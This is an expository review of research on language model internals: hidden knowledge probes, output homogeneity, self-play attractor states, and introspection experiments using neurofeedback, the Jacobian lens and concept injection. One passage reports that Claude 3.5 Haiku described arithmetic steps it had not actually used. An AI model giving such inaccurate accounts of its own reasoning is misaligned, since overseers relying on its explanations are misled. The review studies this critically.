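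Another method is to ask the model whether the answer is correct and use the probability of the token "True". To measure internal knowledge, the paper uses a linear classifier, called a probe, trained on about 2,000 other questions. The probe takes the model's state after it has read both the question and a candidate answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs, and Gemma's probabilities rank the correct answer higher in only three. The "True" method does so in five, and the probe in all eight. However, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 and "Volvo"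 0.080, so it rated both correct answers as more likely wrong than right.

The probe beat the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40 percent, which would raise a K of 0.5 to 0.7. The gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. Llama's gap was small because the "True" method did well, so asking a different question could bring out a good part of what Llama failed to write.

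For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01 lowers that share to 7.2 percent.

A model may still be able to generate an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has about a 37 percent chance of not appearing (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If an answer doesn't appear, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that its probability is below about 0.003. Gekhman and colleagues describe such answers as "practically never" sampled, which is fair if the question is asked only once or twice.

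The experiment also shows recognition rather than recall. The probe reads a state that exists only because someone put the correct answer into the text. That state is prompt-reachable, but the model seldom reaches it by itself. The result doesn't show that "Volvo Buses" was present in the states before the answer was written. The researchers also trained the probe on answers they had labelled, so the method doesn't rely on the model alone.

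Greedy decoding answered 21.2 percent of the questions correctly, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7 percent. If the missing correct answers had been among the candidates, the same probe would have reached 32.0 percent. Always choosing a correct answer when the models had written one would have reached 44.3 percent. Failing to pick out a correct answer therefore lowered accuracy more than failing to write one, though some of the correct samples may have been lucky guesses. Because of the cost, Gekhman and colleagues didn't test models larger than 9 billion parameters.

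### How narrow a model's output is

Testing how much of a wide range a model covers takes requests with many good answers, and factual questions have few. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as requests for a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. They chose 100 of them and drew 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, sampling at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They then used a separate embedding model to turn each response into a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity.

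In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Randomly paired responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Two versions of Qwen produced exactly the same motto. At temperature 2, min-p sampling, which removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2 percent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

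In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object mainly to the comparison with random pairs. Responses to different requests share neither topic nor format, so almost any writer, human or machine, would give more similar responses to a single request. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction, but much less than the first comparison suggests. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

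The best-known example in the study is the metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional PCA plot, the responses of 25 models formed two groups, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to, instead of using embeddings. Of 750 new responses from 15 more recent models, 80.5 percent compared it to a river. Of the 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, 90.2 percent did, and only 3.3 percent compared it to weaving.

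These responses are more concentrated than two equal groups would be, but they also include many rare metaphors. The 43 models produced 144 different comparisons, or 78 without one model that answered with brainstorming lists. The ordinary request could therefore produce the rarer metaphors, but with low probability. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

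Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that usually does the same may be reproducing human habits fairly accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

All these similarities are between texts, as measured by a separate embedding model. Neither study examined the latent spaces of the models that wrote the responses. Repetitive text implies repetitive states, because the same text always produces the same states, but a similarity of 0.8 between two paraphrases doesn't show how far apart their states are.

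### What narrows it

Jiang and colleagues do not establish why models resemble each other. They mention shared training data and contamination by text from other models as possible causes.

A more specific proposal concerns post-training, the further training that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. Part of it uses people's judgements of which answers are better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. They express the reward for an answer *y* as

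reward(y) = quality(y) + α ln p_base(y)

where p_base(y) is the probability that the base model gives the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Post-training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best possible result is

p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ × exp(quality(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ. Suppose the base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. With γ = 3, these become 78, 17 and 5 percent. This has the same effect as sampling whole answers from the base model at a temperature of one third. A small preference for familiar answers can therefore make the most typical joke dominate, even if the optimisation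 works perfectly.

Among 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct, the answer with the higher probability per token under a base model tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. This supports the direction of the bias but doesn't give the size of γ for whole answers, because the estimate uses the average per token while the formula uses the total. An answer that reads more naturally may also be more helpful, so some of the measured α may reflect quality rather than bias.

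Other work traces the narrowing through the stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity, while direct preference optimisation, which trains on choices between two answers, reduced it. After such training, 40 to 79 percent of the questions in the TruthfulQA test produced answers with only one meaning, which may be what a user wants for factual questions. The paper also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *PRISM* (2026) attributes lost diversity to training data and weights as well as to the sampler. This is consistent with the disappointing results of min-p, since a sampler can only choose among continuations that the weights make probable enough.

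### Getting the variety back

Post-training changes how likely a model is to produce a given text, and a different request can change that again. Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about coffee and got the same joke about a mugging each time. In their alternative, verbalized sampling, they ask the model for five jokes and the probability of each. The table gives the average diversity of the results, where 0 means identical embeddings and 100 means no similarity.

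| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time, and recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. Post-training had therefore made much of that model's range of answers unlikely without removing it.

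Most of the gain for jokes comes from asking for a list, though, and the stated probabilities add little. Human raters also saw this pattern, giving the diversity of jokes an average of 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling on a scale from 1 to 4. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear advantage in asking for probabilities over just asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers to a set of simple questions, and the request with probabilities covered 87.2 percent. For a small Llama model, the request with probabilities covered about one percentage point more than the plain request.

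Asking for a list works partly because the model can read the first joke when it writes the second, so it can avoid repeating it. Separate samples have no such connection. A model may give nearly the same answer every time someone asks it to draw from a list of odds, even if it can write down the odds itself. In one test from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the model is told that it produced the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs and is asked to match a target distribution instead.

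Rewording a prompt can also increase measured variety without producing many new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five variations on the request for a metaphor, including an instruction to write as a poet known for startling images. With that instruction, a measure of how many dimensions the embeddings use rose from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of ideas, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The most common idea's share of classifiable responses did fall, from 48 percent to about 35 percent under the strongest rewordings, although many more responses couldn't be classified.

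These requests are short and ordinary, unlike the optimised gibberish in the control experiments. A model might well write "here are five different options" on its own, which would make the rarer answers more likely. Its output after a single plain request therefore underestimates what it can reach by itself in a longer text.

Another way to widen the range is to supply random vectors instead of words. In *Continuous Context Sampling Allows Extending Diversity Boundaries of Large Language Models*, Bystroński, Han and colleagues (2026) observed that putting a pancake recipe before a request for a poem leads to a coherent poem with pancakes in it. To vary the context continuously, they turned the request into an embedding vector and added random noise to every coordinate. A trained network then converted the result into an input vector for Mistral 7B. After the model answered, they used a second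 call to have it rewrite the answer to fit the original request.

On NoveltyBench, a test that sorts answers into groups with different content, 30 answers generated with random vectors covered an average of 16.50 groups. Two methods without random vectors covered 13.60 and 13.31. Combining the vectors with the better of these two methods raised the average to 17.77. Used alone, the vectors gave less useful answers than that method did. Bystroński, Hołysz and colleagues (2025) described an earlier prototype in *Large Language Models as Innovators*. After two rounds, it had raised originality on one test only from 4.148 to 4.160, and they called the gains modest.

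Bystroński and colleagues claim that the newer method produces variations that prompts alone can't. Their results don't establish this, because they compared the method with a few prompting methods rather than searching for prompts that lead to the same texts. The random vector is an outside intervention, a kind of soft prompt, and may well put the model in states that no words produce. But in the second call the model receives the first answer as ordinary text, so there is a text prompt that leads to the final answer. The vectors seem to be a way to find contexts that a user would be unlikely to think of.

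### When a model talks to itself

The clearest way to test what a model reaches on its own is to have it generate a long text with as little outside influence as possible. In self-play, two copies of a model hold a conversation, and each receives the other's messages as if they came from a user. The same weights generate every word except the opening instructions and the markers between turns. The two copies' states differ because each sees the transcript with the roles reversed.

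*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's May 2025 system card, which describes the testing of its model Claude Opus 4. In more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of the model, the copies moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude, and then to symbolic messages with a very small vocabulary. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. According to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), the copies had started with only a minimal, open-ended instruction to interact. That paper also uses the term "attractor state", but for reports of subjective experience that follow prompts about self-reference. Its own result is less informative than Anthropic's because the prompt had already set the subject.

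*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) later found the same drift in some other models. Six models from different companies held self-play conversations of 60 messages, and several converged on spiritual bliss. The models then answered survey and safety questions. The conversations shifted the survey answers and increased the share of safe responses, most of all when they had ended in spiritual bliss. Such an effect is to be expected, because the model still reads the whole conversation when it answers.

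Different models and set-ups lead to different endings. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. They embedded each message with a separate model and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, which left mostly style and manner. Debates between copies of the same model began in a shared region and gradually separated, with each model ending in its own region. Replacing the supporter and opponent roles with neutral ones didn't change the overall pattern, and runs with three random seeds ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping also mention work on DeepSeek-V3 that found several clusters of endings, which could be predicted from the opening conversation.

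One of their measures is much weaker evidence than it appears. For each model, they divide the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own endpoints. They interpret any score above 1 as separation. But with W for the spread of each set and D for the distance between their centres, the score is

(W_A + W_B + D²) / W_A = 1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A,

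which can't be below 1. Two models with exactly the same distribution of endpoints would score about 2. The eight reported scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of them are below 2. Such scores don't rule out separation, since groups can be distinct in some of the 384 dimensions even when their centres are close, but they don't demonstrate it either. The repeated runs are better evidence.

When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's usual region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which adopted habits such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. Where a model usually ends up therefore depends on it reading its own kind of text, and a steady supply of text from another source can shift it.

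### Whether these endings are attractors

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches and then doesn't leave. The system can start anywhere in a surrounding region, called the attractor's basin. If something pushes the system off the attractor but not out of the basin, it returns. Ko and Geiping say they use the term by analogy.

A conversation can't meet the definition literally. The text grows with every token, so the full set of stored keys and values never returns to an earlier state. Without truncated sampling, the model could also change the subject at any point. The term can only apply to a summary of the text, such as its topic or its embedding, and only as a statement about probabilities.

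Two unequal probabilities are enough to make most conversations converge. Suppose that on each turn, a conversation on any other subject has a 10 percent chance of becoming spiritual, and a spiritual one has a 1 percent chance of changing back. After 30 turns, 88 percent of conversations will be spiritual, and in the long run 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91 percent. Real conversations may be more strongly self-reinforcing, because each spiritual message adds to the text that makes the next one likely. Ko and Geiping cite a similar explanation, in which each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than its partner's, and these small biases build up over many turns.

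Calling the place where conversations converge an "attractor" does more than describe past conversations if it helps predict new ones. The repeated debates give some support for this, since knowing which model is speaking helps predict where the conversation will end. The missing test is to insert one unrelated message into a conversation that has already converged. Researchers could then measure how often and how quickly the conversation returns to where it was, and compare that speed with how quickly new conversations get there. The debates between different models are only a partial substitute, because the disturbance continues at every turn.

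## What a model can report and control in its own states

Two copies of a model can pass through thousands of states in a long conversation without describing any of them, so different experiments are needed to find out whether a model could describe its states. These experiments have to distinguish between having a state, using it, reporting it, and controlling it on request. A model has a state if a researcher can measure it in the model, and uses the state if changing it would change what the model does next.

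A model can use internal states without reporting them. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the same year. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 using several internal mechanisms, including one for sums near 92. When asked how it had done so, it listed intermediate steps that it hadn't used. For another problem, rounding down 5 × √0.64, the steps it listed did match its computation.

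A model's description of its own state may be accurate without coming from that state. Textbooks explain how to add, so a model trained on them can recite the standard method, and that description will be correct whenever the model happens to use the method. A report is better evidence that the model has access to its state if the report changes when the state changes but the input text does not.

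### Neurofeedback

In human neurofeedback, people see a measure of their own brain activity, such as a fear score while they look at pictures of spiders, and learn to raise or lower it. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this to language models. They took sentences from a dataset called ETHICS, which contains first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the model's states at one layer over all *n* tokens and measured how far the average lay along a fixed axis w:

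score = w · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

They turned the score into a label of 0 or 1. They then prompted the model with up to 256 labeled sentences, without explaining what the labels measured.

One axis was the direction that best separated the states of moral sentences from those of immoral ones. The others were principal components, from the first to the 512th. Most of the components overlapped little with the morality axis and had no obvious meaning.

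In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. Llama 3.1 8B improved with more examples. It learned the morality axis fastest and best, and did better on early principal components than on late ones.

In the first control task, Ji-An and colleagues prompted the model to imitate one of the labels, and it wrote a sentence of its own. They measured control by Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores for the two labels divided by the typical spread within each. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an observer can correctly guess the intended label from the score 69 percent of the time when d is 1 and 84 percent of the time when d is 2. Control was again strongest for the morality axis and stronger for early components than for late ones. Llama 3.1 70B could sometimes push its scores along the morality axis beyond their normal range,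 although the researchers hadn't asked for extreme values.

The model exerts this control mostly through the words it writes. If it writes about returning a lost wallet, it will have the states that such a sentence produces, even if it can't influence them in any other way. In the second control task, the researchers therefore supplied the sentence themselves, choosing it at random from the dataset, so that only the text before it differed. The pattern across axes was similar, but the effects were much smaller. They were close to zero in early layers and grew with depth and model size. When a prompt targeted the axis of a particular layer, the effect built up gradually until that layer, levelled off, and dropped sharply at the last layer.

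The fixed sentences are better evidence of control because the model couldn't simply choose words that produced the right states. Any instruction changes the states that come after it, but here the change tended to go in the requested direction. Control was not very precise, though. When the model wrote its own text, prompts targeting an early principal component usually moved that component less than prompts targeting other axes did.

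A more basic problem with the reporting task is that the text determines the state, so the label is also a property of the text. For the morality axis, a model can do well by working out that the labels roughly follow morality and then judging the new sentence, as it would in any classification task. Ji-An and colleagues say they don't claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. One test would be to give the same sentences and labels to a different model. If it predicted the labels equally well, the first model's success would not be evidence of special access to its own states.

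### Is there a low-dimensional "metacognitive space"?

Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the axes a model can report roughly span a "metacognitively reportable space" with far fewer dimensions than the latent space. They describe a similar space for control. Their results show that some axes are easier to report or control than others, which is a weaker claim.

Performance in these experiments had no clear cut-off, so the number of reportable dimensions depends on how much accuracy one demands, whereas a linear subspace has a definite number of dimensions. Reportability also did not behave like membership of a subspace. The model reported the morality axis better than any of the principal components tested, even though that axis is a mixture of principal components and overlaps only slightly with most of them. The axis's meaning seems to have mattered more than how easily the model could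 report its parts.

The number of examples also limits what we can conclude from a failure. As with the linear readouts discussed earlier, there are far fewer texts than dimensions, so even a learner with complete access to the states couldn't identify the intended axis from 256 examples unless it started with a preference for some axes over others. A preference for meaningful or high-variance axes would produce the pattern that Ji-An and colleagues found. The model also fell well short of their ideal observer, a theoretical upper bound, but that could be due to limited skill at learning the rule, limited access to the states, or both.

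### The Jacobian lens

Another approach is to start from what a model could put into words and look for the matching states. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. (Gurnee was also the first author of the 2025 study of line breaks.)

An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a state from a middle layer by the unembedding to find out which tokens it favours. This assumes that a direction means the same in a middle layer as in the last one, and in earlier layers the results are often gibberish. The Jacobian lens instead measures how a small change to a state carries through the layers above it. Let x be the state at one position and layer, and x′ a state near the top of the stack at the same position or a later one. The Jacobian ∂x′/∂x is a table of slopes, in which each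 entry gives the change in one number of x′ per unit of change in one number of x. Averaging these tables gives a single matrix for each layer:

J = average of ∂x′/∂x over 1,000 text samples and all such pairs of positions

The lens then treats J as a replacement for all the remaining layers:

lens(x) = softmax(U norm(Jx))

Here U is the unembedding, and the result ranks the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model has width 2, its final coordinates are the logits of tokens A and B, and the upper layers on average swap the two coordinates. A middle state of (2, 0) then favours B. The Jacobian lens would show this, but the logit lens would give A.

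Averaging over many texts separates a state's general effect from its effect in a particular text. A state that represents a spider might make "eight" more likely in one text and "web" more likely in another. Across many texts, the common effect should be to make the model more likely to output "spider" at some point.

Each token has its own direction at each layer, called a lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so weighted sums of lens vectors may be able to produce every state in the latent space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states built from only a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space component of any other state is the nearest point in this set.

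This set is thin because only a limited number of words can be active at once, but it still allows many combinations. With a vocabulary the size of Llama's, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁰² ways to choose 25 tokens.

The J-space component also accounts for little of a typical state. After subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, its share of the variance never exceeded 10 percent. The lens gave mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It was informative from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers, and after that it mainly gave the next token.

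### What changes when the J-space component changes

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. At the colon just before the answer, the lens ranked "Soccer" highly, and the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the state's component along the "Soccer" vector with one of equal size along the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby".

This is unsurprising, because they had selected the lens vectors for their effect on words. For a stricter test, they derived vectors in another way. They recorded the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about" each concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into its J-space component, which held a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder.

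A similar test used questions with an unspoken intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. Replacing "spider" with "ant" along the lens vectors changed the answer to six. The researchers also averaged states over other prompts that implied each intermediate concept, which gave a separate vector for each one, and split that vector too. The table compares the results of swapping each part.

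| Part swapped | Naming task: new item among the five likeliest outputs | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

All the changes in the naming task had the same length, so the results show which directions have more effect per unit of length, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size. A component with 6 or 7 percent of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so the remainder is normally almost four times as long as the component. However, in a related experiment described below, the remainder had little effect even at several times the strength, so length can't explain most of the difference.

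The two-step questions matter more for the idea of a shared workspace, because the lens's construction doesn't guarantee that lens vectors take part in unspoken reasoning. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. This suggests that the swap doesn't work merely because the "ant" vector happens to contain some of the vector for "6". On a set of 50 such questions, swaps along the lens vectors succeeded 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

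Other tasks use the same information without going through the J-space. In one set of experiments, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" along the lens vectors while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then named French as the passage's language and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

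The count of characters in a line is an even clearer case, because it enters the J-space only when the model is asked for it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the top lens tokens. When the prompt asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties changed that answer to 65 but left the line breaks where they were. The model used the count in both cases, but its answer and its line breaks depended on separate versions of it, so a correct answer does not directly show the mechanism that breaks the lines.

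### Concept injection

Concept injection tests self-report by changing a model's activations without changing the text it reads. The experimenter tells the model that someone may have planted a thought in its activations, adds a concept's vector to them, and asks what the model detects. The text contains no clues to the concept, which avoids the main problem with the neurofeedback reports.

Gurnee and colleagues adapted the method from earlier work on introspection. They injected a single lens vector across the user's message and read the output at the point where the model's answer names the thought. In most trials, the model named the injected concept. With the vector for "lightning", for example, it named lightning at that point, but the vector didn't make it write "lightning" elsewhere in the answer. The J-space component of a concept's vector worked nearly as well as the lens vector,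 while the remainder seldom worked.

They also found that some attention heads copy J-space content from one position to another unusually strongly. Switching off the 1 percent of heads that copy it most strongly lowered the rate at which the model named the injected concept from 54 to 9 percent. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't lower it. The model's report therefore depends on information carried forward from the altered states.

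A success rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a model that always claims to detect something will never miss an injection. This version of the experiment isn't suited to measuring false alarms, because the researchers began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and tested only which thought it would name. Without any injection, the most likely word was "elephant". The lens had also ranked "elephant" highly while the model was reading the prompt, so the answer matched a concept that was active but had not been injected. The experiment supports the claim that the model can name an active concept, but not that it can recognise when a concept came from outside.

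### Holding a concept in mind on request

To test control, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on something while it copied out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". When the subject was citrus fruits, "orange" was the top lens token across a range of layers in the middle of the word "crookedly". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither instruction changed the copied sentence. Such words almost never appeared in the lens output without an instruction.

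That baseline overstates the models' control. Mentioning the concept in the prompt, without an instruction to think about it, put it in the J-space nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept had about the same effect as mentioning it. But describing the concept as irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often than a mention alone did in every model tested, so the models had some control beyond responding to the word itself. When Opus 4.5 was asked to count silently, between 14 and 56 percent of the numbers at the top of the lens were correct, depending on how the instruction was worded.

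Another experiment shows that this control can be shallow. The researchers gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens. The researchers also used a linear measure of whether code is Python, with the J-space component removed. The instruction hardly changed this measure, although real Python code changed it strongly. Across four kinds of property, including verb tense and capital letters, instructions shifted such measures by at most about one standard deviation, compared with three to six for texts that really had the property.

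Instructions therefore changed the label more readily than the underlying representation. The weak effects that Ji-An and colleagues found with fixed sentences might also be changes mainly to the label. Splitting their morality axis into a J-space component and a remainder would show whether the instruction moved anything apart from words about morality.

A model's internal states may also reflect its failure to control them. When the prompt told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept while copying, the concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway. "Damn" also appeared in 82 percent of trials, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 percent. In the corresponding base model, the figures were 30 and 17 percent. Neither kind of word appeared in either model when the prompt said to think about the concept. The words could be a reaction to the failure or to a prohibition that is hard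 to obey. Gurnee and colleagues call their interpretation speculative because they haven't shown that the failure causes the words. Comparing trials where suppression succeeds with trials where it fails would help decide between the two explanations.

### How much fits, and what depends on it

About 25 lens vectors were typically active, but several vectors can belong to one idea. To count ideas, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present in the J-space at any comma, and one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list was present once the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet. The J-space seems to have held the category, spread over many words. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

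Two simultaneous tasks interfered with each other only when one involved calculation. Citrus fruits and farm animals appeared together at the same token about as often as chance would predict. A concept and the answer to a sum shared a token in 9 percent of cases, compared with the 29 percent expected by chance. The answer appeared at all in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent.

A broader test removes the J-space's contents. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the state's components along the ten most active lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to near zero. Performance barely dropped on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment judgements and extracting answers from a passage. It dropped sharply on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, where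 Sonnet 4.5 with the deletion did worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5. The size of the drop doesn't simply depend on a task's difficulty or how much thought a person would need, and the researchers can't yet predict how the deletion will affect a new task.

The deletion reduced the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps. This fits the earlier point about depth, since the model doesn't have to keep a result in its states once it has written it down. It also means the J-space isn't a fixed limit on how much reasoning a model can do over a long text.

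Deleting the contents of the J-space also changed how models wrote about experience. When asked to narrate their stream of consciousness, they normally used the language of thinking and feeling, but with the contents deleted, their writing was flatter and more mechanical. Their writing changed in the same way when they described someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore supports a way of writing about experience, whoever the subject is, and the experiment can't show whether a model's statements about itself are accurate.

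### Objections to the J-space

The comparison with a global workspace comes from a neuroscience theory in which the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when a shared workspace broadcasts it to them. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, examine the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They regard consciousness as this availability, while Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. The measurements of report and control don't depend on whether such availability is consciousness.

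Dehaene and Naccache's main objection was that information in the brain's workspace switches on abruptly, and the original draft hadn't shown this for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment that fed the model mixtures of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the state followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38 percent of the way up, it settled close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. They saw this in the full state, without the lens, so the boundary isn't only a product of their method. But the switch also appeared outside the J-space, somewhat later and less cleanly, and it resembles the plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found in much smaller models. An abrupt switch alone is therefore weak evidence for a workspace.

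Dehaene and Naccache also think that 25 concepts is a lot, since people can usually hold three or four items in working memory. The word lists largely answer this point. Dehaene and Naccache see the transformer's lack of loops as a larger difference. The brain can sustain a thought through recurrent activity, whereas a transformer has only a fixed number of layers and the text it writes. They suggest that depth and continued writing may partly make up for this.

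One test proposed in the commentary concerns holding information across a gap. In Anthropic's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with distracting words between them. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Preliminary results suggest that deleting the J-space's contents makes the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words are adjacent. The commentary grew out of several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, so its criticism is well informed but not independent.

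The way the lens is built also weakens one piece of evidence for broadcasting, the finding that MLPs amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some of this difference is expected, because lens vectors are by definition directions whose effects carry through to the last layers. A fairer comparison would use directions that have equally large effects on late states but no connection with particular words. The selective effects on reasoning are less open to this objection, since a vector chosen for its effect on the output could just as easily have changed the continuation of the Spanish passage.

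The lens also has only one vector per token, so a concept such as blackmail appears only as the fragment "black". In one experiment, swapping the subject of factual questions changed the answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its vectors for them may not match those of the number tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tried to cover longer words by averaging the model's states just before each of about 12,700 common words. These new vectors worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, but sometimes gave the final answer instead of the intermediate step. The model can therefore report some of what the J-space leaves out, even though this lens misses it.

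The main experiments used Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public. Anthropic has released its prompts and code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a version for open models. Sensible word lists from open models would show that the lens works on them too. Showing that they have a J-space in the stronger sense would require repeating the swaps and deletions and again finding that these alter reports and unspoken reasoning while leaving routine text prediction largely intact.

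## What extends a model's reach

A prompt sets the text a model starts from, but doesn't change which state each text produces. Steering also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but lets it reach states that no text produces. Further training changes which states texts produce, so even old prompts lead to new states.

| Means | What it changes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Text from outside | How likely each state is | Someone or something has to find the right text |
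| States fed back as input | Which inputs are possible, and usually the weights too | Unreadable steps, slower training |
| Steering | Which states are possible | Access to the model's internals, less fluent text |
| Further training | The map from texts to states | Computing time, side effects on other texts, often less variety |

Soft prompts belong with steering in this table, and sampling settings with outside text.

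### Words from outside

A model is extremely unlikely to write most prompts by itself, but a user can type them directly. Outside text can therefore raise the chance of reaching a prompt-reachable state from practically zero to certainty, though it never adds to the set of such states.

Outside text, such as documents, search results and error messages from code, can also supply facts that aren't in the weights. If a question depends on this morning's exchange rate to five digits, a model that guesses among 100,000 equally likely values will be right once in 100,000 tries on average. A program that looks up the rate can put it into the text every time.

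A model's weights and the tokens in its context determine its state, so a prompt leads to the same state whoever or whatever wrote it. Extending the model's reach therefore does not require a person. The claim that a model needs a human to reach more of its latent space can only mean that people find useful texts that nothing else finds.

Several results described earlier are evidence against that. In the Wikitext experiments, a search program found prompts that few people would type. In the experiment with favourite animals, a prompt written by a model worked nearly as well as the researchers' own instruction. That comparison gave the researchers' wording an advantage, because the model's task was to reconstruct it.

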